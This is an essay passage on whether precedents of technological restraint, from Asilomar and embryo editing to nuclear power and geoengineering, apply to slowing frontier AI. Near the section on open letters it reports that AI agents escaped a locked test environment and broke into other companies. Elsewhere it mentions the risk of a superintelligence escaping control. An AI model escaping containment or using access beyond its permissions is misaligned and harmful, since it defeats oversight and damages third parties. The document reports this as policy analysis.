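There could also have been a second case that went unnoticed. A child with one corrected letter of DNA would look like any other child, and a tester would need to know where to look and have the parents' DNA for comparison. The world learned about He's twins because he wanted fame. Outsiders can be slow to learn of a disaster even when the treatment is legal. A child died in March 2025 in a Shanghai trial that edited body cells, and the death became public in July 2026, when journalists reported it. Desperate parents will evidently pay a great deal,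 and local oversight can fail. City News Service's *Shanghai Dismisses Researchers After Probe Into Child's Death in Gene Therapy Study* (2026) reports that investigators later found that the hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial without enough safety evidence and that the family had put 5.3 million yuan towards the research.

The two explanations can be told apart only after editing becomes safe and profitable. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) calls for long-term safety data from several generations of primates. Suppose researchers produced those data and companies had paying customers ready. If governments then kept their bans for ten years and no clinic abroad offered editing, the prohibition would have shown strength of its own. If clinics opened in permissive countries, or legislatures lifted their bans one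 after another, the second explanation would look right. A lawful change would not necessarily mean that restraint had failed, since a moratorium is meant to allow time for evidence. It would be a much worse sign if a company started a pregnancy abroad before that evidence was in.

Mitochondrial donation shows how such a prohibition can fail. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, used the technique for a Jordanian couple and did the embryo transfer in Mexico because of American rules. The mother gave birth in 2016. Britain had by then legalised the procedure after years of public consultation. Both prohibitions failed to hold once doctors thought the technique good enough and parents wanted it. Editing nuclear DNA arouses stronger opposition, so that prohibition may last longer. Even so, the second explanation has better support so far. Fear of punishment may explain why companies are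 asking permission, but it cannot explain why they all appeared when they did.

### What gets cheaper

Limits on frontier AI would face this commercial pressure from the start. The bans on embryo editing came before there was an industry, yet a few small companies were enough to begin a campaign against the American ban. Training a single AI model can cost a developer more than Preventive's $30 million. Opponents of a moratorium on frontier AI would have products, customers and far more money for lobbying, and a reason to spend it every time the moratorium came up for renewal.

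Investment can also make restraint easier to enforce. He Jiankui worked with a forged certificate and had little oversight. A company with investors, a known address and staff who fear prison has more to lose, which fits Sandberg's finding that commercialisation is sensitive to bans. The danger would come from AI companies moving to countries with looser rules, as many people fear will happen with embryo editing.

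Falling costs matter most when they affect the step that regulators control. Gene editors may become very cheap, but anyone who wants an edited baby still needs eggs, a skilled embryologist and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy. A government can therefore enforce its ban through fertility clinics. With AI, the easiest thing to control is the large number of chips needed for training. But chips improve, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. A fixed limit on training compute would therefore allow more capable models over time, and more people could afford to break it in secret. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, whereas the rule against transferring an edited embryo does not need to change as editing becomes cheaper.

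### The harm from one breach

The prohibition on edited babies survived He's experiment partly because he did limited damage. The three children may suffer, and their descendants may inherit the changes, but the experiment did not endanger anyone else. It gave neither He nor China an advantage that others felt they had to match. Governments had time to investigate, punish him and close gaps in the law, and his example probably made other scientists more cautious.

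Some breaches of an AI limit could turn out the same way. If a company trained a model slightly above the limit and the model proved only a little more useful than its predecessors, a government could fine the company and order it to delete the model. But a company that profited from the breach would attract imitators, which He Jiankui did not. If the company published the model's parameters, nobody could recall every copy. And if the model were a superintelligence that escaped human control, people might have no chance to learn from the mistake.

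The number of breaches a prohibition can survive depends on how much harm the first one does. Advocates of AI restraint could therefore set a limit well below the level they consider dangerous, so that the first violator would probably produce something governments could still contain. But a wider margin would also rule out more systems that are useful and harmless.

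## Recombinant DNA: scientists who halted their own work

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In July 1974, eleven American biologists publicised the dangers of their own field and asked colleagues around the world to join them in postponing the experiments they considered riskiest. Researchers complied although no law required it, and federal safety rules followed in 1976. Critics of the comparison with AI reply that these biologists depended on government grants and had little to sell, whereas companies build frontier AI for profit.

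### From one student's plan to federal rules

To copy a gene, a researcher cuts it out with an enzyme, joins it to a carrier such as a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) and puts the combination into a bacterium. The gene is copied as the bacterium multiplies. The usual host was *E. coli*, some strains of which live in the human gut.

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz gave up the plan, and Berg suspended the work that winter. In 1972 she found a much easier way to join DNA from different sources and used it to combine the virus's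 genes with a plasmid. She then destroyed the product instead of putting it into bacteria.

Other researchers went ahead without the virus. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed that bacteria would copy plasmids joined in this way. They then worked with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, to copy frog genes. Boyer's account of the first experiment worried scientists at a conference that June, and they voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. Berg chaired the committee that wrote the 1974 letter.

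In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

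That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 people came, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, according to the NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). They agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The safest experiments required lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the riskiest required airlocks, showers and air pressure low enough to keep germs from drifting out.

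The participants also proposed using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They kept three kinds of experiment off limits: copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 turned these ideas into detailed rules. They continued to ban some experiments and also banned the deliberate release of altered organisms. For permitted work, they set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The middle biological level required a strain so weakened that only one bacterium in 100 million would be expected to survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

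The technique was useful in cancer research, drug manufacture and agriculture, so a total ban would have stopped much harmless work. Grading the experiments avoided this. Breadth of use, one of the eight claimed differences, is therefore a strong objection to banning a whole technology but a weaker one to restricting its dangerous uses, provided someone can tell which those are.

### How the rules were relaxed

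The NIH began easing the guidelines at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80 per cent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain from the guidelines (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, co-wrote a proposal to turn the NIH's rules into a voluntary code. In February 1982, the agency's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

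Experience supported relaxing the rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic disease. That record can't show how much of the early caution was necessary, but the episode does show that a precaution can end in an orderly way when the evidence is reassuring. Biologists also never worked under strict rules for long. The original pause lasted about seven months, and many of the later restrictions lasted only a few years.

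### Why biologists complied

The field was small enough for a group of scientists to reach most of the people capable of doing the experiments. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes Berg debating the hazards until midnight with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. Cohen and Boyer, whose experiments had caused much of the alarm, signed the 1974 letter.

Time's *Doomsday* compared the pause with a 1939 appeal in which a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and that first appeal failed. Physics was also a small field, so the failure shows that having few actors doesn't guarantee agreement, although it makes agreement easier.

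The NIH could also enforce its guidelines by withdrawing money. They at first bound only research that the agency supported, but it funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. Other federal agencies soon imposed the same rules on the researchers they funded. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, relied on scientists' sense of professional duty as well as their fear of losing grants. He preferred guidelines to legislation partly because he could revise guidelines more quickly.

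Scientists had another reason to cooperate: politicians were threatening to legislate. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, one version of which would have stopped all the research until the risks had been assessed. None passed, though several states and local governments adopted their own rules.

Most laboratories gave up little by complying, because they could do other experiments in the meantime. Mertz lost more, because she might have used her 1972 molecules to become the first person to copy a gene in this way. Cohen and Boyer did it first, and their names went on the patent.

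### Genentech and synthetic insulin

The commercial stake in recombinant DNA was small in 1974 compared with what came later, but it existed before the Asilomar meeting. Cohen submitted an invention disclosure to Stanford's licensing office in June 1974, a month before he signed the letter calling for a pause, and Stanford applied for a patent that November. According to Yi, Berg knew of the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions, and most scientists in the field did not learn of it until later.

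Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976 to make drugs with the new technique. Their main target was human insulin, since diabetics then relied on insulin from pigs and cattle. Several university teams were also trying to copy the insulin gene. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues discovered the breach in February but went on working with the copies for a time before destroying them. The matter came out through a rumour. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote of the young scientists there that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

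This breach happened in a university laboratory covered by the guidelines, so the power to withhold grants did not prevent it. Competition had weakened the professional norm within two years of Asilomar, even among people whose funder could punish them.

Genentech found a lawful way around the rules. Copying natural human insulin DNA required a laboratory with the highest containment level. Boyer instead hired chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not cover because they were aimed at unknown fragments of animal and viral DNA. In December 1977 the company announced that it had used bacteria to produce a human hormone, somatostatin, and in September 1978 it announced that it had done the same with insulin. The drug company Eli Lilly then signed a contract with Genentech.

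This was partly a success for the guidelines, since they pushed a company towards a method that avoided the hazard they addressed. Most other companies also followed the rules. Johnson describes their compliance as voluntary, while the National Library of Medicine credits pressure from the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies. Either way, companies could comply by doing the work carefully. Nobody asked Genentech to give up insulin, so the case is weak evidence about whether a company would forgo its main product.

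### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore opened the 1975 meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and the military use of the technique. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who should control research, as well as eugenics, but did not invite him. The participants included journalists and a few lawyers, but nobody represented the public or people living near laboratories.

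Critics had good reason to object, because people whose lives might be at risk deserved a say. At a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, the Yale researcher Francis Black had argued that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer. The NIH added six non-biologists to its advisory committee at the end of 1978, at the insistence of the health secretary. Fredrickson doubted that lay members could judge the science, but later decided that they had helped calm the political dispute.

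Leaving out weapons had a less visible downside. By the time the scientists met, the Soviet Union had already set up Biopreparat to make weapons with the new biology. In 1982 the NIH committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA for weapons but voted against it, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered the subject. This was legally correct, but the Soviet Union was breaking the Convention, and guidelines attached to American grants could not have stopped it.

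The narrow agenda probably also helped the meeting succeed. Participants had three and a half days, and they could agree on lab safety measures such as airlocks more easily than on eugenics. The United Nations later failed to agree on a cloning treaty, partly because some countries insisted that it cover research cloning too. Organisers of an AI agreement would also have to choose between covering every serious danger and reaching a rule that people accept.

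### Mirror life

In a more recent case, scientists gave up a project to create mirror bacteria before anyone was able to make one. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but nature mostly uses only one form of each. Natural proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to stop it.

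Kate Adamala and John Glass began working on a mirror cell in about 2018. In December 2024 they were among 38 researchers who warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build one without compelling evidence of safety. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass call themselves passionate defenders of scientific freedom who seldom ask for a ban. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the group published a 299-page technical report with the warning and estimated that the ability to build a mirror cell was at least a decade away.

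The danger is still theoretical. A mirror bacterium would find less usable food, and the Russian-language news site KZ24 reports that British scientific advisers thought its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting cells. But nobody can test a whole mirror organism without first making one, which is what the scientists want to prevent.

Researchers and funders have largely respected the call so far. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and that several American funders have said they will not pay for it. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), an account of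 a meeting with 125 participants, describes divided opinion, with some people seeing mirror biology as an attractive basis for manufacturing or medicine and others seeing a line nobody should cross.

The science kept advancing. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", since laboratories had already built several of its parts, according to BBC Science Focus. KZ24 reports that the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone from creating it, and that specialists met in Singapore in September to discuss regulation. РБК-Україна says that American government documents now mention mirror organisms and that the White House may be preparing restrictions on dangerous biological research.

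Most proposals would allow individual mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, and prohibit only mirror cells that can reproduce. Such a cell would clearly be prohibited, but the steps towards making one are harder to classify. A mirror ribosome, the structure that builds proteins, would help make these drugs but would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell.

Adamala and Glass had wanted to build mirror life, so their decision to give it up shows restraint, not just lack of interest. But they gave it up ten years before it could be built, when there were no customers and no rival was close. The case is good evidence that experts can come to oppose their own goal and persuade funders to do the same. It will be a better precedent for AI if the restraint lasts once a laboratory can build mirror life.

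### Open letters about AI

AI researchers have deliberately borrowed from the biologists. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where they drew up 23 principles. Under these, developers should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety, and AI systems that improve themselves should be strictly controlled. Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind was among the signatories. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but they did not specify any experiment to stop or any body to enforce them, and the race between companies sped up.

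The institute's next major letter, in March 2023, called for an "immediate pause" of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported more than 1,100 early signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer announced such a pause, and Musk unveiled his own AI company, xAI, that July. The institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety.

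Most of the people who signed these two letters had no frontier model to stop training, but "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, was signed by employees of the leading companies. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist among the first signatories. The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, so that progress might outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

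The signatories did not promise to stop anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, and The Decoder points out that the signatories disagree among themselves. Their letter explained that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Amodei and his colleagues asked for a way to make everyone wait, whereas Berg's committee could announce that its own members would.

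OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. The letter may have made such statements easier, but the break-ins are at least as likely to have prompted them.

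### Does commercial funding remove the levers?

The critics are right that officials can't stop an AI company's training run by withholding grants, because these companies are funded by investment and sales. Governments can still put pressure on them through control over advanced chips and public contracts, or by passing laws. The NIH could use its grants to impose rules while Congress was failing to pass any, but an AI moratorium with legal force would probably need legislation.

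Containment was also easier for the biologists. A weakened strain of *E. coli* was nearly as useful for copying genes as a healthy one, so a laboratory lost little by switching. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on those for biological laboratories, but customers want AI systems that can work in the outside world. Cutting a system off from the internet or making it less capable removes much of what they pay for.

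AI employees, however, may have more influence over their companies than biologists had over the NIH, because companies compete fiercely to hire them. They can also coordinate across rival firms. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing some of the Pentagon's demands, which concerned domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories thought the government was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. A public list of names reduces that fear a little.

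Such pressure has worked before, though not always for long. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The protest led Google to pledge not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in 2025. Employees may also use their influence for other purposes. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just fired, and he returned within days. Many AI employees own shares in their companies, so a long halt could cost them a lot of money.

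The concentration of expertise is a better reason for optimism. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and many of the people who run that work signed the July letter. If they all refused a particular step, their employers would struggle to replace them quickly. But press reports name only American companies, and an agreement among these employees would not bind Chinese developers. Expertise also spreads, as it did when Mertz stopped and others down the corridor went ahead, using the method she had helped to invent.

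## Nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials: giving up economic value

The biologists who paused their work in 1974 gave up little money, and hardly anyone has made money from edited embryos yet. Critics who think AI is too valuable to forgo can therefore set both cases aside, but they can less easily set aside technologies that countries or companies held back when billions of dollars were at stake.

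To find such cases, AI Impacts started a project on resisted technological temptations. Its researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then picked promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger completed three studies in March 2023, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists his rough estimates of what each case cost.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who resisted | Extent of restraint |
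|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups | No country has deployed it |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Voters, protesters and regulators | Some countries closed their plants or almost stopped building them |
| Human challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Research ethics boards | Common for some diseases, late for COVID-19 |

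The project went looking for restraint, so it can show that people sometimes forgo great value but not how often they do.

### Nuclear power in four countries

Countries have made very different choices about nuclear power. France committed to reactors after the 1973 oil crisis, without a parliamentary debate, and gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from them. The United States kept its reactors but nearly stopped building new ones. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), only two reactors begun there since 1978 have been completed, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Germany decided to close its plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster. In a 2011 referendum, 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to bring it back.

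Heninger's estimate for the United States starts with the roughly 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity the country generates a year. He assumed that a fifth of this moved from coal to nuclear power, and that nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour under better regulation. Saving $20 on each of those 800 million megawatt-hours comes to $16 billion a year. Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year, and lower carbon emissions would avoid some $30 billion of climate damage.

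The $20 figure is optimistic, partly because it depends on American builders matching South Korean costs, which are about a quarter of American ones. If the new reactors replaced gas instead of coal, there would be almost no direct saving, though the country would still avoid about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of climate damage a year. Gas has taken over much of coal's share of electricity generation since 2010. Most of what the United States gave up was therefore cleaner air and less climate damage, which power companies can't sell.

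Germany's choice was more deliberate. Heninger cites a study which found that closing half the country's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 early deaths from air pollution. The benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was about $0.2 billion. German politicians debated the closures in public before going ahead. But AI Impacts set out to study people who hold back for the sake of others, whereas many Germans and Italians feared for their own safety.

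### Why the building stopped

Heninger mainly blames regulation for the American halt. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Regulators kept changing the rules during construction, so builders had to redo finished work. The Institute for Progress reports that 72 per cent of the cost increase in one sample of plants came from indirect costs, such as spending on engineers and managers. It says most observers trace these costs to regulation.

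Other researchers attribute less of the cost overruns to regulation. In Chandler (2020), *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S*, MIT engineers who examined 50 years of data describe safety rules as only one of many causes. Last-minute changes to suit local conditions also cost a lot, and later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first. Some of the rules also had good reasons. Cato Institute's *Would a Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* cites a 1975 fire that burned through a room full of cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and describes the effects of regulation as hard to separate from those of bad management.

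International comparisons help to separate rising costs from public opposition. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France between the 1960s and the 2000s, while they halved in China. A later correction by Liu and colleagues puts recent French construction at more than $10 a watt. France's protesters had much less success than America's, so costs can rise even where opponents lose. China kept its rules stable, lent cheaply to state-owned companies and learned to make parts domestically for half the price of imports.

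*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, covers 349 reactors in seven countries and concludes that rising costs are not inherent in the technology. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that the study picks its data selectively and leaves out interest. Interest accumulates while a half-built plant waits for a new permit or a court ruling, so figures that exclude it understate how much delays cost the industry.

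Opposition can raise costs even without winning a vote. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build where politics was more pro-environmental. Since both kinds of plant need concrete, steel and skilled labour, the difference suggests that local resistance contributed to the higher nuclear costs.

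Some of the opposition to nuclear power had commercial backing. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper by Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), found that American fossil fuel companies gave more to politicians after Chernobyl, and that recipients voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to speak against it, though they showed no special interest in other safety questions. Makarin, Qian and Wang estimate that the decline in nuclear power after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, but they warn against taking the figure literally.

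Chernobyl cannot have begun the American halt. It exploded in 1986, eight years after the United States last began building a reactor that it would finish that century, though the accident may have slowed work on unfinished plants and prevented a recovery. Research that Aleh Cherp co-wrote, summarised by IIIEE, an institute at Lund University in Sweden, offers another explanation. Rich or large countries adopted nuclear power when their demand for electricity was growing fast and they lacked huge fossil fuel reserves, and by the 1990s few such countries remained. Slower growth in demand and rising costs probably explain much of the American halt, with regulation and protest making both harder to reverse. Germany and Italy are better evidence that politics alone can stop a working technology.

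None of this stopped nuclear power worldwide. The Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* counts 112 Chinese reactors operating, under construction or approved in 2026, against 94 in the United States, which has none under construction. More than 30 countries have pledged to triple the world's nuclear capacity by mid-century. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are paying for some of the revival because they need electricity for data centres.

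### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means altering the climate on purpose. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* reports that experts worry most about methods that reflect sunlight. Heninger studied one such method, in which aircraft would release tiny particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) estimates that this would directly cost $1–10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, roughly a thousand times as much.

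No single actor would receive all of that benefit. Heninger estimates that a large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year after costs. An oil company would gain little and might lose customers to a backlash, while a coastal city could protect itself for the same price or less by building levees. Most of the benefit is also in the future, so a country could wait until 2040 and still receive most of it. Heninger judges the risks, which include altered rainfall and damage to the ozone layer, to be much smaller than those of unchecked warming, a confident judgement given that nobody has tried geoengineering at scale.

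Until 2006 scientists hardly discussed geoengineering in print. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, published an essay taking it seriously, and the number of papers rose from one or two a year to more than 50 by 2009. Outdoor experiments met more resistance. In 2012 a British team abandoned a plan to spray water from a balloon, partly because of a dispute over a patent. A Harvard team planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, and the team called off the flight. Harvard ended the whole project in 2024.

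This restraint reinforces itself, because governments will not deploy a method without evidence that it is safe, and opponents cite the lack of evidence when they block the experiments that could provide it. But it depends on researchers needing grants and permission. In 2022 the founder of Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched balloons of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without seeking permission. The Mexican government announced a ban in January 2023, and the company continued in the United States, selling "cooling credits" to customers. The amounts released were far too small to affect the climate. A better-funded company, Stardust, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles and hopes for government contracts.

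Governments have reacted in opposite ways. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024 and Florida made it a felony in 2025, with some support from people who believe aircraft already secretly spray the public with chemicals. Britain's research agency ARIA committed about £57 million in 2025 to a programme that allows small outdoor experiments. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) observes that advocates increasingly present these technologies as an emergency remedy. No country has yet deployed one, but the norm against them must now restrain investors as well as universities such as Harvard.

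### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, thousands of people receive a vaccine or a placebo and researchers wait to see who falls ill. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose a few dozen vaccinated volunteers to the disease and get results in about two months. Scientists have used such trials for malaria, cholera, influenza and other diseases. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) argues that earlier challenge trials for COVID-19 could have saved trillions of dollars.

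Heninger thinks ethics boards are the main obstacle to challenge trials. Congress created the American system in 1974 after a series of scandals, including experiments that gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children. A board can stop a study, and the researchers cannot appeal. Board members may become notorious if they approve a study that kills a volunteer, but the researchers get the credit for a great discovery, and nobody blames the board for deaths that a faster trial might have prevented. The members therefore have good reason to be cautious, even when 38,000 people offer to take part, as they did during the pandemic. Heninger does not identify a board that turned down a COVID-19 vaccine challenge trial, so his explanation is plausible but unproven in this case.

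His estimate of the delay is also shaky. He assumes that researchers could have finished preparing a challenge trial by July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna began their final trials, and that it would have taken two months instead of the four those trials took. But he also says that preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months, and at best eight. If researchers had started preparing in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and taken eight months, a two-month trial would have run from September to November, when Pfizer announced its results. Without preparations before the pandemic, a challenge trial could have saved almost no time.

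A bolder plan would have skipped the preparation and exposed volunteers to sick people in March 2020. Heninger thinks this might have saved six months but calls the estimate very speculative, because factories might not have been ready and a rushed vaccine might have frightened the public. He estimates that a two-month gain would have prevented about 100,000 deaths in the United States by one method and 20,000 by another.

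Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that a challenge trial would have saved one to eight months and 720,000 to 5,760,000 years of life. The upper estimate of years of life is exactly eight times the lower, so the dispute is almost entirely about how many months a trial would have saved. A sceptic quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Human challenge trials* (2020) argued, largely correctly as it turned out, that it would save few, because with nearly 100,000 new cases a day an ordinary trial would soon have enough infections.

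According to Burrell's *First, Do Harm*, Britain took a decisive step towards the first COVID-19 challenge trial on 17 February 2021. Britain had by then been vaccinating people for two months, and the trial was designed to find a suitable dose of virus, not to test a vaccine. This caution spared some volunteers a risk that doctors did not yet understand. Many more people may have died because of it than it protected, but the evidence for the largest estimates of those deaths is thin.

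### The lessons AI Impacts drew

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. He doubts that Pfizer could have survived if it had infected volunteers against the rules. This applies more to drug companies, which need doctors and regulators to trust them, than to Make Sunsets. Korzekwa also thinks scientists have the most influence early on, as Crutzen's essay suggests, and he concedes that AI is past that stage.

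Korzekwa also concludes that keeping a technology out of use slows its improvement, because companies learn by building. Nuclear power partly supports this, since reactors became cheaper with practice in South Korea and China, but American builders paid more even when they repeated their designs. AI companies learn from customers and use the income to train new models, so limits on sales might slow research. A company could still make a dangerous advance inside its own data centres without selling anything, and Korzekwa is very unsure how much limits on deployment would help.

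In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that ordinary regulation could stall AI for about 50 years without a global police state, just as American regulation stalled nuclear power while the rest of the economy grew. He says that industries cluster in a few places, and that when regulators destroy a cluster, it seldom reappears abroad. China now has the world's largest nuclear construction programme, but Heninger replies that copying a technology is much easier than inventing one. China began with imported reactors and a French design, and even its newest experimental reactors descend from models that American and German engineers ran in the 1960s. On this account, a halt in the leading country might delay unknown forms of AI but would do little to stop others from catching up with known ones.

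Korzekwa notes another difference that weakens the comparison between AI and nuclear power. Nuclear risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so a country that builds half as many roughly halves its risk. If a single AI system could endanger the whole world, restraint as patchy as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

He also says the biggest reason to doubt these precedents is that nobody knows who could have captured the value. That doubt is justified, because the largest sums in Heninger's table would have gone to the public in small shares, while in the nuclear case coal and gas companies profited from restraint and could pay to encourage it. Much of the resistance was to harms people could see or imagine near their homes, such as harms from a reactor down the road or a balloon overhead. Protests against data centres are the nearest equivalent for AI, but neighbours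 who object to noise and electricity bills may be satisfied if the company builds elsewhere.

### How much money AI brings in

AI companies and their investors expect to capture a great deal of the value themselves. In 2023 Korzekwa put annual AI funding at around $100 billion. The figures for 2026 are much larger, though they differ in quality:

- Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) gives the chip maker's published results, including $89 billion from data centres in one quarter. A listed company's accounts are the most reliable evidence here.
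- Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up from $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). These are company plans, and some of the money will pay for things other than AI.
- OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion in September, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on a single source. Such figures project recent sales over a whole year and are the least certain of the three.

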